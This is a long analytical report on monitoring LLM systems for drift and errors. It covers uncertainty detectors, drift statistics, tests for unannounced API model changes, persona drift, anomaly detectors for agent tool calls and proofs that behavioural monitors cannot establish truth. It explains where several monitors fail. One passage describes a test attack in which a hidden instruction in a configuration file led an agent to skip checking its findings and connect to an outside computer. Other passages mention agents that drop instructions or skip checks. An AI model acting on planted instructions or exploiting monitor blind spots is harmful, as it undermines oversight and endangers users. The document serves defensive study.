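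Supporters of uncertainty scores can reply that many errors do vary, and that catching those is very useful even if others are missed. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, make a version of this argument for a detector that reads a model's internal states. They say it can't detect systematic errors from incorrect training data or mistakes in reasoning, only cases in which the model lacks the relevant knowledge. But when they tested it on wrong answers of every kind, its AUC was 0.76 to 0.94. They conclude that uncertainty is "a major source" of errors.

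In one test, rejecting the 20% of questions with the lowest scores raised accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%. For every 1,000 questions, this would withhold about 76 of 143 wrong answers, or just over half. The exact figures need some caution because the paper elsewhere reports 56.7% accuracy for the same model and dataset.

A high AUC doesn't prove that the errors came from uncertainty. The researchers trained the detector on answers labelled right or wrong, so it may have learned which kinds of question the model usually fails. That would make it useful, but it could be detecting some persistent errors as well as those caused by uncertainty.

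Counting flickering errors, the ones that vary when a question is repeated, is more direct. By Darshan's original definition, they made up 23% to 84% of all errors, depending on the model and dataset. Under a stricter test of whether two answers mean the same thing, the range was 44% to 93%, and flickering errors were the majority in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The stricter test probably overstates the share, because two replies can give the same wrong name and fail to match when only one adds a detail. The original definition probably understates it, because an error counts as a ghost, or repeated error, when only two of three answers match. The counts also include some refusals. One model said three times that it couldn't determine a cathedral's religion, and the researchers counted this as a ghost.

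The evidence therefore supports the claim that uncertainty accounts for a substantial share of errors, often more than half, but it does not support any single percentage. The share also depends on the questions and would probably be low on a set like TruthfulQA.

Suppose 60 of 100 errors vary and 40 are persistent, and a check catches 90% of the varying errors and 5% of the persistent ones. The check is well worth using because it removes 56 errors. But 38 of the remaining 44 are persistent, so users who ask the model again will usually get the same false answer.

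## How drift detection works and what it catches

Some persistent errors begin on a particular day, for example when a provider replaces the model behind a company's chatbot. Drift detection can show that something changed that day. It doesn't require known correct answers, so a company can run it on everything the system produces. What it catches depends on what has changed, and people use "drift" to mean at least four different things.

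### Four kinds of drift

The online shop's assistant from the earlier example could experience all four.

| What changes | Example | Would a monitor of the assistant's outputs detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | In December, more customers ask about gifts | Only if the new questions get noticeably different answers |
| The world | The shop cuts its returns period to 14 days but leaves the old page in the index | No, because the assistant still says 30 days |
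| The model or its serving software | The provider switches to a compressed version of the model | Often, if the change affects something the monitor measures |
| An agent's conduct during a long session | After 200 steps, the agent stops checking whether a refund is due | Often, if the monitor records the agent's actions |

Textbooks usually call a change in the questions "data drift" and a change in the world "concept drift". With concept drift, the monitor may report drift on the day the answer becomes correct, because the assistant starts to say 14 days when the shop deletes the old page.

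An alarm on live traffic doesn't identify the cause. If the assistant refuses more requests this week, customers may be asking stranger questions, or the provider may have tightened its safety rules. A company can rule out the first explanation by sending the same test prompts every day, but those prompts won't show how its customers' questions have changed.

### From a baseline to an alarm

Most drift monitors follow the same procedure:

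1. Choose features to measure, such as the length of answers, the share of refusals, the embeddings of the text, the tools an agent calls, or token probabilities.
2. Record those features over a baseline period, perhaps four weeks in which the system seemed to work normally.
3. Measure them again over a recent window, such as the past week, and calculate how far the two periods differ.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a chosen level.

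A common measure for step 3 is the population stability index (PSI). If category *i* has a share *bᵢ* in the baseline and *rᵢ* in the recent window, then

PSI = Σ (*rᵢ* − *bᵢ*) ln(*rᵢ* ÷ *bᵢ*).

Suppose the shop's assistant used to answer 80% of questions, abstain on 15% and escalate 5% to staff. Last week the shares were 70%, 20% and 10%.

| Outcome | Baseline | Last week | Contribution to the index |
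|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Abstain | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| Escalate | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.062 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no important change, so the monitor sends no alert even though escalations have doubled. If the shop gets 10,000 questions a week, its staff now handle 1,000 of them instead of 500.

The rule of thumb also doesn't account for sample size. Chance alone would produce an index of 0.062 or more about one time in five with 100 questions in each period, but less than one time in a million with 1,000 in each. An index of 0.062 therefore gives the shop good reason to investigate only with the larger sample.

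The shop could set a separate alarm for escalations, which would have caught this change, but more alarms mean more false ones. Twenty alarms checked weekly, each with a 1% chance of going off by mistake, would produce about ten false alarms a year.

The choice of baseline also affects what a monitor detects. If escalations rise steadily from 5% to 10% over ten weeks, comparing each week with the one before will show an increase of only half a percentage point each time. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline would show the full increase, but that baseline becomes less useful as the shop's products and customers change.

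### Detecting a change behind an API

Companies usually send requests to a model on the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API). The provider can alter the model, compress it or move it to different hardware without changing its name. One attempt to monitor five models by running a benchmark four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a much cheaper test. It sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them). These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together. The test therefore compares averages from ten replies before and ten after a possible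 change:

*S* = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

To test whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups and recalculate *S*. If few shuffles give a value as large as the original, the model or its serving software has probably changed.

For a laboratory test, the team made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. The table gives the results and the cost of a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

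| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer text samples | 0.670 | $146 |

The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, a small adjustment to the model's weights after one example conversation. It may be more accurate than the algebra questions, though the margins of error overlap, and it costs less than a thousandth as much as either alternative. All three methods had more trouble detecting LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

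The researchers then checked 189 real endpoints (models offered by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. At the usual 5% significance level, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint. They therefore raised an alarm only when *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. A value of 1.0 means token probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule would miss many of the small changes that the test detected in the laboratory.

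It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. There is no independent record of what the providers changed, so nobody can calculate how many alarms were false. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably for a trivial change. The tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests an update to how the software converts text to tokens.

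*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for model changes that works without log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. The test uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With the randomness setting (temperature) at zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts tiny variations in the calculation can produce either one. A small change to the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now produces only one.

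Prompts that get more than one answer are fairly easy to find. The program sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. It then takes 50 reference samples for each of five prompts, and later checks need only three samples per prompt. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three samples will match 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which is why using several prompts helps.

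On altered models like those in the earlier laboratory test, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only output text cost $67 and reached 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI recorded one of them in its changelog. On 29 January, it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others may have a similar explanation.

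These tests don't show whether a change matters to users. One step of fine-tuning may never alter an answer that anyone reads. But a customer who finds that a provider has substituted an entirely different model has good reason to repeat any tests it ran before adopting the old one.

### Degradation that went unnoticed

Faults in serving software can make a model worse even when its weights stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three such faults affecting its Claude models. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that these included requests sent to the wrong servers and stray characters inserted into answers. At its worst, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Chauvin and colleagues note that the degradation went undetected for weeks, so Anthropic's own monitoring had missed it.

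A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from average accuracy. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of answers right, and a fault lowers this to 60% on 16% of requests. Overall accuracy then falls to 85.2%. A daily check of 100 answers has a standard error of about three percentage points, so this 4.8-point drop could easily be mistaken for random variation.

The alarm rule from the 189-endpoint study would probably have missed it as well. If the fault affected 16% of the hourly test requests, token probabilities in those replies would have had to change by a factor of about 500 to move the average by 1.0. Other faults are much easier to detect. A program that counts characters from unexpected writing systems should quickly find a fault that puts Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

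A model's instructions can also change without an announcement. Three times in 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). According to Chauvin and colleagues, the company blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. A daily test of xAI's API would presumably have missed a prompt that applied only on X, so a monitor has to test the product people use.

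In a well-known 2023 study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. Chishti's team describes this as a change without a new version, but Chauvin's team points out that the study explicitly compared different versions. The drop matters to a company whose software runs the code automatically, but it doesn't show that the model became worse at programming, because correct code will fail to run if the model surrounds it with extra text.

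Chishti and colleagues also ran a small test, giving 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the web interface. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suggest an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but ordinary randomness could explain it just as well. A model that passes a test 80% of the time will pass one day and fail the next 16% of the time, and the team saw this kind of variation when it repeated identical prompts. They acknowledge that they chose their alarm levels by intuition and that strict levels could cause too many false alarms.

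They recommend checking each important type of task separately, since an update can improve average performance while breaking one task. In their test, database and authentication functions remained stable while tasks that required JSON changed more. The shop would therefore have one alarm for refund questions and another for questions about opening hours.

### Combining signals into one score

Agents call tools and exchange messages as well as writing answers, so a monitor has more to measure. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

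| Group and weight | The three measures |
|---|---|
| Response consistency, 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; similarity of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use, 0.25 | Which tools an agent calls; their order; the settings it uses |
| Coordination, 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; whether agents keep to their roles |
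| Behavioural boundaries, 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; how often people intervene |

The index averages the three measures in each group and adds up the weighted results. An agent's first 20 interactions provide the baseline. The index then covers rolling windows of 50 interactions and triggers an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Like the PSI, this index can hide a large change in one place. If tool use scores 0.40 and the other groups score 0.95, the index is

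0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 0.81,

which is comfortably above the alarm level. With the other groups at 0.95, the score for tool use would have to fall below 0.15 to set off the alarm. An agent that began calling the payment tool in unusual ways could do serious damage before then.

The index isn't purely behavioural either. Measuring how well confidence matches accuracy requires knowing which answers were right, and people have to notice mistakes before they can intervene. In a system that nobody checks, those measures would be missing or misleadingly good.

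All of the evidence comes from 847 simulated workflows. In the simulation, drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks and stable ones 87.3%, but these figures depend on how Rath built the simulation and don't measure how often real agents drift. The limitations section is confusing because it refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation periods of up to 18 months, as if the agents had been real. A company could use the list of measures as a starting point, but it would have to set an alarm level using its own records, since the paper gives no false alarm rate for its level of 0.75.

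### Persona drift

Over a long session, a coding agent may forget an instruction such as "test the website before you say it works". Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, calls this persona drift and offers a detector for agents whose internal states users can't inspect. The detector compares each new prompt from the user with two lists of short example sentences, one describing good habits and the other describing mistakes the user has complained about. An embedding model measures the similarity, and the score is

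drift score = average similarity to the three closest good examples − average similarity to the three closest bad ones.

The averages give some examples more weight than others. If the score is low enough, or the prompt closely matches one bad example, the program adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

The program scores what the user writes rather than what the agent does, so its name is misleading. A request to put a password directly into the code would set off a warning even if the agent had followed every instruction so far. If the user types "please continue" and the agent then skips the test, the score does not reflect the mistake.

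The published accuracy figures also need careful reading. With general maxims as examples, the AUC was 0.51, no better than chance. Rewriting them as concrete actions raised it to 0.79, and a later version reached 0.92. But for that version Wang had added examples based on test prompts the detector got wrong, so 0.92 is too optimistic. The abstract reports 0.83 on separate data from real sessions, but the body of the paper says those results will come later. The body does report a similar figure, 0.835, but for the original 100 prompts, which Wang wrote.

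Wang estimates that about 80% of the false alerts in his own sessions came from automatic system messages that the program treated as user prompts. A filter can remove those, but he doesn't report what share of ordinary prompts set off a false alert.

To test whether a warning changes what the agent does, Wang gave six models 20 risky prompts, with and without the warning. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.830 without the warning and 0.840 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the four kinds of behaviour tested, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly, by 0.071. With four tests, there is a fair chance that at least one will reach significance by luck, so this result needs repeating.

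### Unusual sequences of actions

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file it reads. The agent may then call tools in an unusual order or use them for a different purpose, even if its written replies look normal. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents an anomaly detector that learns from records of an agent's normal tool calls.

The main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. From past sessions, the detector learns that the agent looks up a patient's symptoms before it contacts a department, and it flags any session with those steps in the wrong order. If the order is normal, a language model checks whether the steps make sense together, so the detector should also flag a session in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

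The paper reports accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). These figures imply a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each of two agents, one in a clinic and one that handles company purchases. The false alarm rates below follow from the same figures.

| Language model in the detector | Clinic: anomalies caught | Clinic: false alarms | Purchasing: anomalies caught | Purchasing: false alarms |
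|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |

The detector sometimes caught more anomalies but also raised more false alarms. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the clinic sessions without the learned rules, it caught 78% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on about 2% of normal sessions. With the rules, the detector caught another 19 anomalies in every 100 but raised four times as many false alarms. A company would have to decide whether the additional detections justify the additional false alarms.

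That decision depends on how rare anomalies are. In the test, half of the sessions were abnormal. Suppose a clinic handles 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are abnormal. With DeepSeek-V3, the detector would catch about 96 of them but also raise about 3,330 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. The clinic would need a low-effort way to separate the real alarms from the false ones.

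The team also tried the detector on a working agent at a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 anomalies that testers created. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings, and replaced a normal web address with a script that connected to an outside computer. The detector flagged both changes. This evidence from a real system is encouraging, but the attacks were deliberate tests, and the paper gives no false alarm rate for this trial.

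Agents can also misbehave without an attacker, for instance by repeating an action until they run out of time or money. A simple counter can stop an agent that makes the same call 50 times, but a loop that varies slightly is harder to recognise. *TrajAD*, by Liu and colleagues, trained a small model to find such loops, along with failed steps and agents that continue after finishing a task. Because the model learns from labelled examples of mistakes, it could catch a loop that an agent has had since its first day, which a detector that learns from the agent's own history might treat as normal.

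Precision was 83% and recall 82%, compared with 79% and 69% for the same model without this training. The researchers created the anomalies by altering successful sessions, so naturally occurring mistakes may be harder or easier to find. The main results don't include a separate false alarm rate.

False alarms matter less if responding to them takes little time. *TrajAD* proposes sending an agent back to just before its mistake to try again, which may take only a few seconds if nothing was wrong. But this works only if the detector finds the right step and the agent hasn't already done something irreversible. The trained model correctly identified both the step and the error in 54% of cases, compared with less than 10% for the untrained models. In the remaining cases, the agent might go back to the wrong place and repeat the mistake.

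## Why behavioural signals cannot establish that an answer is true

An answer can become false without any change in the system that gives it. So even if a company's drift monitor has raised no alerts for months, its assistant's answers may no longer be right, and a more sensitive monitor wouldn't help.

### One answer on two days

In the earlier example, the online shop cut its returns limit from 30 days to 14 on 1 September, but its assistant still retrieves the old policy page. On both 31 August and 1 September, it tells customers, "You can return items within 30 days." If customers ask the same mix of questions on both days, the wording, length and token probabilities of the answers are the same, and so is the retrieved page. But the answer about returns stops being true on 1 September.

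The general argument has three steps:

1. A behavioural monitor's verdict depends only on the behaviour it observes and on a baseline.
2. The same behaviour and the same baseline can occur in two states of the world, one in which the answer is true and one in which it is false.
3. The monitor therefore gives the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

A monitor that passes the answer misses the error on 1 September, and one that flags it raises a false alarm on 31 August. Adding randomness doesn't help. If the monitor flags the answer with probability *q*, it is wrong with probability *q* on 31 August and 1 − *q* on 1 September. These add up to 1, so a monitor with a 2% chance of a false alarm on 31 August has a 98% chance of missing the false answer on 1 September.

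The argument depends on the second step, which doesn't hold for every answer. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 whatever the shop decides, and a program can confirm this by multiplying. Comparing the answer with a baseline would not confirm it, since a model that has always output 381 matches its baseline. Behaviour alone can also show that some answers are wrong. If the assistant gives the limit as "30 days, or two weeks", the answer contradicts itself. But most questions that people ask a shop's assistant, or ask a chatbot about herbicides, concern facts that could have been different.

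The second step can also stop being true after a while. Once staff refuse a few parcels, customers will complain, and a monitor that reads incoming messages may detect the complaints. These are evidence from outside the model, since they arise only because staff applied the new policy. But they come too late for customers who have already relied on the false answer.

### A drift statistic that stays at zero

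In their paper on RADE, a framework for deciding when a system should answer, search for evidence or ask a person, Abbas and colleagues propose a simple drift statistic for updates. Let *gₜ*(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* of a system chooses for request *x*, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a person or authorising an action. The drift between one version and the next is

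*D* = probability that *gₜ*(*x*) ≠ *gₜ₊₁*(*x*).

A company estimates *D* by running both versions on a fixed set of test requests. If the old version answered all 200 requests and the new one sends six to staff, *D* is 3%, and someone can look at those six. As the paper points out, a change isn't necessarily a fault, because an update may improve the outcome.

The table applies the statistic to the shop, assuming that the outcome type stays the same for every other request.

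| Date | Event | Limit in force | Assistant's answer | True? | *D* since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | None | 30 days | 30 days | Yes | – |
| 1 September | The shop changes its policy | 14 days | 30 days | No | 0 |
| 10 September | The shop deletes the old page | 14 days | 14 days | Yes | 0 |

The outcome type is "answer" throughout, so *D* stays at zero both when the answer becomes false and when it becomes true again. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic can't detect a change in an answer's content if the outcome type stays the same, and they say companies should pair it with a task-specific score for correctness. They intend it only to make "silent policy change visible", where "policy" means the system's way of choosing outcomes, not the shop's rules on returns.

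As in the earlier concept drift case, a statistic that compared the wording of answers would trigger its only alarm on 10 September, when the answer becomes correct. An operator who treated every alarm as a sign of error might then restore the old page.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, studied when the questions and answers alone are enough to work out how many answers are wrong. They studied this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and assumed that a developer has labelled examples from the old conditions but only unlabelled inputs from the new ones.

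Without further assumptions, a developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy under new conditions only if the available data determine how likely each label is for each new input. That information would also be enough to build the best possible classifier, so determining accuracy is as hard as building that classifier. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the proof holds even with perfect knowledge of the old examples and the new inputs.

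The paper gives an example in which the same data fit two different error rates. A simpler version, with invented numbers, uses a program that sorts the shop's messages into complaints and other messages. The program labels any message containing the word "refund" as a complaint. Staff label 1,000 messages in July.

| July | Complaints | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "refund" | 450 | 150 |
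| Doesn't contain "refund" | 50 | 350 |

The program gets 150 + 50 = 200 of 1,000 messages wrong, an error rate of 20%. In August nobody labels any messages, but 780 out of 1,000 contain "refund", up from 600. This increase has at least two possible explanations.

| Explanation | What stays the same | Calculation for August | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often a message with or without "refund" is a complaint | 25% of 780 + 12.5% of 220 | 22% |
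| Label shift | How customers word complaints and other messages | 10% of 800 complaints + 30% of 200 others | 14% |

Under covariate shift, the mix of messages has changed, but the word "refund" is as good a sign of a complaint as it was in July. Under label shift, complaints have become more common and must now make up 800 of the 1,000 messages to produce 780 with the word. The program has become worse in one case and better in the other, and the shop can't tell from the unlabelled messages which has happened. Without either assumption, any error rate from 0% to 100% is possible.

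The returns policy is an even harder case, because the right answer changes while the questions stay the same. On 1 September, a method that assumes each question still has the same right answer would report the old accuracy.

Useful estimates are still possible. If the shop knows which kind of shift has occurred, it can calculate the August error rate exactly. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method called Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. If 80% of the old answers were right, the threshold is the score that 80% of them exceed. If only 70% of the new answers exceed that score, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

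On most of the datasets tested, the accuracy estimates from the best version of this method were off by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average, a large improvement on earlier methods. They were off by about 7 to 18 points when images showed new subtypes of familiar categories. The tests used image classifiers and a small text classifier, so the figures may not apply to chatbots. The assistant's confidence was the same on 1 September as the day before, so the method would have estimated that the assistant's accuracy hadn't changed.

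### Learning from true statements alone

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mathematical version of whether a detector could learn what is true from a large enough collection of true statements. The analysis starts from a list of possible worlds, each of which makes some statements true and the rest false. The detector isn't told which world is the real one. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can look up whether a statement is true in any given world and whether the model would produce it. To succeed, it must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether the model produces any false statements.

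"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" considers a collection of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. It proves that a detector trained only on true statements can learn to tell whether a model makes false ones exactly when it could also work out from those true statements which world it is in. Earlier work by the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that few collections of worlds allow this.

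Suppose the shop's returns limit could be any number of days, or the shop could have no limit. The assistant tells customers that they can return items at any time, and the detector receives only records of accepted returns, such as "accepted on day 3".

If the limit is 14 days, the detector will receive records for days 1 to 14 over and over, and must eventually report that the assistant is wrong. If there is no limit, the records might still begin with a long run of days 1 to 14. The detector would then mistakenly report the same thing before receiving a record for day 15. A long run of days 1 to 15 can cause the same mistake, and this can repeat without end. A detector that is eventually right about every possible limit can therefore keep returning to the wrong verdict when there is no limit.

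A single refused return on day 15 would settle the matter by showing that customers can't return items at any time. The second theorem uses this idea to show that a detector can succeed for any list of worlds if it receives both true and false statements, all correctly labelled. The detector reports a problem once it finds a statement labelled false that the model would produce, and reports none until then.

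(The paper's own illustration is mistaken. It uses worlds that each consist of the multiples of one number, and says that no detector can succeed with them. But the largest number that divides every example so far will eventually identify the world. The theorem itself doesn't depend on this illustration.)

The negative result is less discouraging in practice than it sounds, because it requires the detector to work in every world on the list, whatever order the examples come in. If the only possible limits were 14 and 30 days, the detector could start with 14 and switch to 30 after an example of a return accepted after day 14, and it would eventually be right. Companies can often narrow the possibilities like this. The theorem also treats a model that produces one false statement the same as a model that produces thousands, so it doesn't rule out a detector that catches most false statements.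 Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether it would be easier to detect only that the share of false statements exceeds some level.

The positive result requires that every possible statement eventually arrive with a correct label, but it sets no deadline. If the label that exposes the model is the millionth, the detector will report no problem until then. The paper doesn't establish how many labels a company would need or what happens if some are wrong. The theorem also applies to the model as a whole rather than to any particular answer, and it leaves out prompts. Finally, it assumes that the truth never changes. A record of a return accepted on day 20 in August would mislead a detector in September if the return policy had changed by then.

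A drift monitor has even less information about what is true than the detector in the negative result. That detector is given statements known to be true, while the monitor's baseline consists of the assistant's past answers, whether or not they were right.

### When flagged answers are wrong more often

Supporters of monitoring can accept this and still argue that a company needs warning signs rather than proof. Unusual answers may well be wrong more often than ordinary ones, which would make a monitor useful. The numbers below are invented.

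| | False | True | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 170 | 200 | 15% |
| Not flagged | 470 | 9,330 | 9,800 | 4.8% |
| All answers | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |

A flag raises the chance that an answer is false from 5% to 15%. Of the 200 flagged answers, 30 are false, compared with about 10 in a random 200. If a check catches 80% of errors and each wrong answer loses $200, as assumed earlier, it is worth spending up to $24 to check a flagged answer and up to about $7.70 to check an unflagged one.

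However, 470 of the 500 false answers (94%) pass without a flag and would reach customers even if reviewers corrected every flagged error. The absence of a flag lowers the chance of error only from 5% to 4.8%, so it gives little reason to trust an answer.

The monitor supplies only the table's totals of 200 and 9,800. Someone has to check answers against outside evidence to learn how many in each group are false. Without those checks, the company wouldn't know how the error rate of flagged answers compared with that of unflagged ones.

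The relationship can also disappear after the company measures it. Suppose 1,000 of the true, unflagged answers gave the 30-day limit, and the shop then cuts the limit to 14 days. If the assistant gives the same 10,000 answers next month, the monitor will flag the same 200 and none of the 1,000 that have become false.

| After the policy change | False | True | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
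| Flagged | 30 | 170 | 200 | 15% |
| Not flagged | 1,470 | 8,330 | 9,800 | 15% |
| All answers | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 | 15% |

A flag no longer gives any information about whether an answer is false. The error rate has tripled, but the monitor's output has not changed.

### Classifiers that read internal states

Looking inside the model is more promising. In the tests described earlier, classifiers trained on internal states were better than other scores at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and they had some success with persistent errors. These results do not establish that the classifiers detect truth.

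To create training data for their detector, Bhatnagar and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each of a model's answers with a reference answer and label it right or wrong. The detector therefore depended on outside evidence of which answers were right, supplied by the people who had compiled the reference answers.

When the researchers trained the detector on one set of questions and tested it on another, its AUC mostly stayed between 0.75 and 0.93. This suggests that it had learned fairly general signs of the model's uncertainty and not just the quirks of one dataset. But all four datasets contained questions with fixed reference answers, so the tests don't show what would happen if the facts changed.

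One version of the detector runs before the model has written anything, using only the model's internal states as it reads the question. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.87, depending on the model and dataset. There is no answer yet to compare with the facts, so this version predicts whether the model is likely to get the question right. The researchers propose using that prediction to send difficult questions to a stronger model.

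Given the same customer question and the old policy page, the shop's assistant has the same internal states on 1 September as on 31 August, apart from tiny variations in the calculation. A classifier that uses those states will therefore give the answer the same score on both days. Retraining the classifier would help only if the new labels reflected the 14-day limit.

Internal states could reveal more when the model has information that contradicts its own answer, as in the polar bear example from Simhi's team, and a classifier might detect this kind of error. The shop's assistant has no such information, because nothing it learned in training or retrieved from the index mentions a 14-day limit.

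### Monitors that read the documents

A monitor would do no better if it also read the documents the assistant retrieves, as the support checkers described earlier do, because the old page supports the 30-day answer on both days.

Reading the shop's current policy page helps, because that page differs between 31 August and 1 September. But it provides this outside evidence only after someone at the shop edits it. If the manager announces the new limit by email on 1 September and nobody updates the page until 4 September, the monitor will approve the false answer for three days. Abbas and colleagues recommend that companies report how up to date their sources are as well as how often answers pass verification.

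The three-step argument applies to any set of inputs, including documents. A monitor can't distinguish between two states of the world that give it the same inputs. Each additional source reduces the number of such cases, so it helps to ask which of a monitor's inputs would differ if the answer were false. A monitor that reads only the assistant's answers and the old page has no such input.

### Questions with known answers

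The simplest addition is a set of test questions whose answers the company already knows. Every morning, a program could verify the assistant's answers by asking how long customers have to return an item and comparing the reply with an answer key, which provides the outside evidence. If the key lists 14 days, the test will catch the false answer on 1 September.

The test is reliable only if the answer key is correct. If the shop forgets to update the key, the program will pass the false answer on 1 September and report an error on 10 September, when the assistant starts to give the right one. Building the key automatically from the pages in the assistant's index would cause the same problem, because the key and the assistant would both rely on the outdated page. Someone who knows the policy from another source has to maintain the key.

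Known-answer questions also leave most answers untested. An assistant that gives the right returns limit may still be wrong about sale items or delivery charges. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. The permanent set shows whether the update has broken something that used to work, and the fresh set can reveal problems nobody anticipated when writing the first one.

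### A product with drift detection but no fact-checking

According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, this free software intercepts each action an AI agent tries to take and checks it against the rules of the company using it before the agent carries it out. The post calls it the first toolkit to address all ten risks on OWASP's list for agents, which is separate from the lists for language model applications discussed earlier, but also warns that "no security layer is a silver bullet".

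A later self-assessment, Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), is much more cautious. It compares the toolkit with OWASP's first list for language models, which had a separate entry for overreliance, and finds that the toolkit covers nine of the ten risks partly and none fully. The tenth is outside the toolkit's scope. Microsoft explains that the assessment against the agent list checked only whether a feature existed, while this one tested whether the feature worked and whether an attacker could get around it.

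Overreliance is one of the nine risks rated "Partial". The table covers the main features behind that rating and the lack of fact-checking.

| Feature | What it is meant to do | Limitation in the self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Drift detection | Compare an agent's output with a baseline and report large differences | It never blocks an output |
| Confidence threshold | Stop actions with a confidence score below the minimum, 0.8 by default | None of the connected agent frameworks supplies a score |
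| Adversarial evaluator | Run eight kinds of attack against the company's rules | It is a testing tool and doesn't run during live use |
| Fact-checking | – | The toolkit has none |

The self-assessment describes the confidence threshold as "dead code", meaning that it is in the program but has no effect. Setting the minimum to 0.99 would change nothing, but a manager who saw only the setting would have good reason to think the toolkit was holding back doubtful actions.

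The drift detector compares texts with SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool that measures how much two sequences have in common. If the assistant changes its answer from "You can return items within 30 days." to "You can return items within 14 days.", 34 of the 36 characters still match, for a similarity of 0.94. A correct answer in entirely new words would score much lower. If the policy changes and the assistant repeats its outdated 30-day answer, the similarity is 1.

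Microsoft recommends adding an option to block outputs that drift too far. This might stop an agent that has started to produce nonsense. For the returns question, though, it would let the familiar false answer through and could block a correct one with unusual wording.

The rating seems generous. The self-assessment defines overreliance as accepting a model's outputs uncritically and without verification, but none of the features in the table verifies an answer or prompts a user to do so. The page also lists two other features: a mode that records what the rules would have blocked, and a trust score for agents that includes output quality. It doesn't explain how the toolkit would measure that quality without a way to check facts.

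The self-assessment suggests telling users that the toolkit detects unusual behaviour that correlates with overreliance but "does not verify factual accuracy". The disclaimer about accuracy is clear and useful, but the claimed correlation needs evidence, and the page provides none. Overreliance is something that users or other programs do, so measuring the correlation would require a record of which answers were wrong and which of those they accepted.

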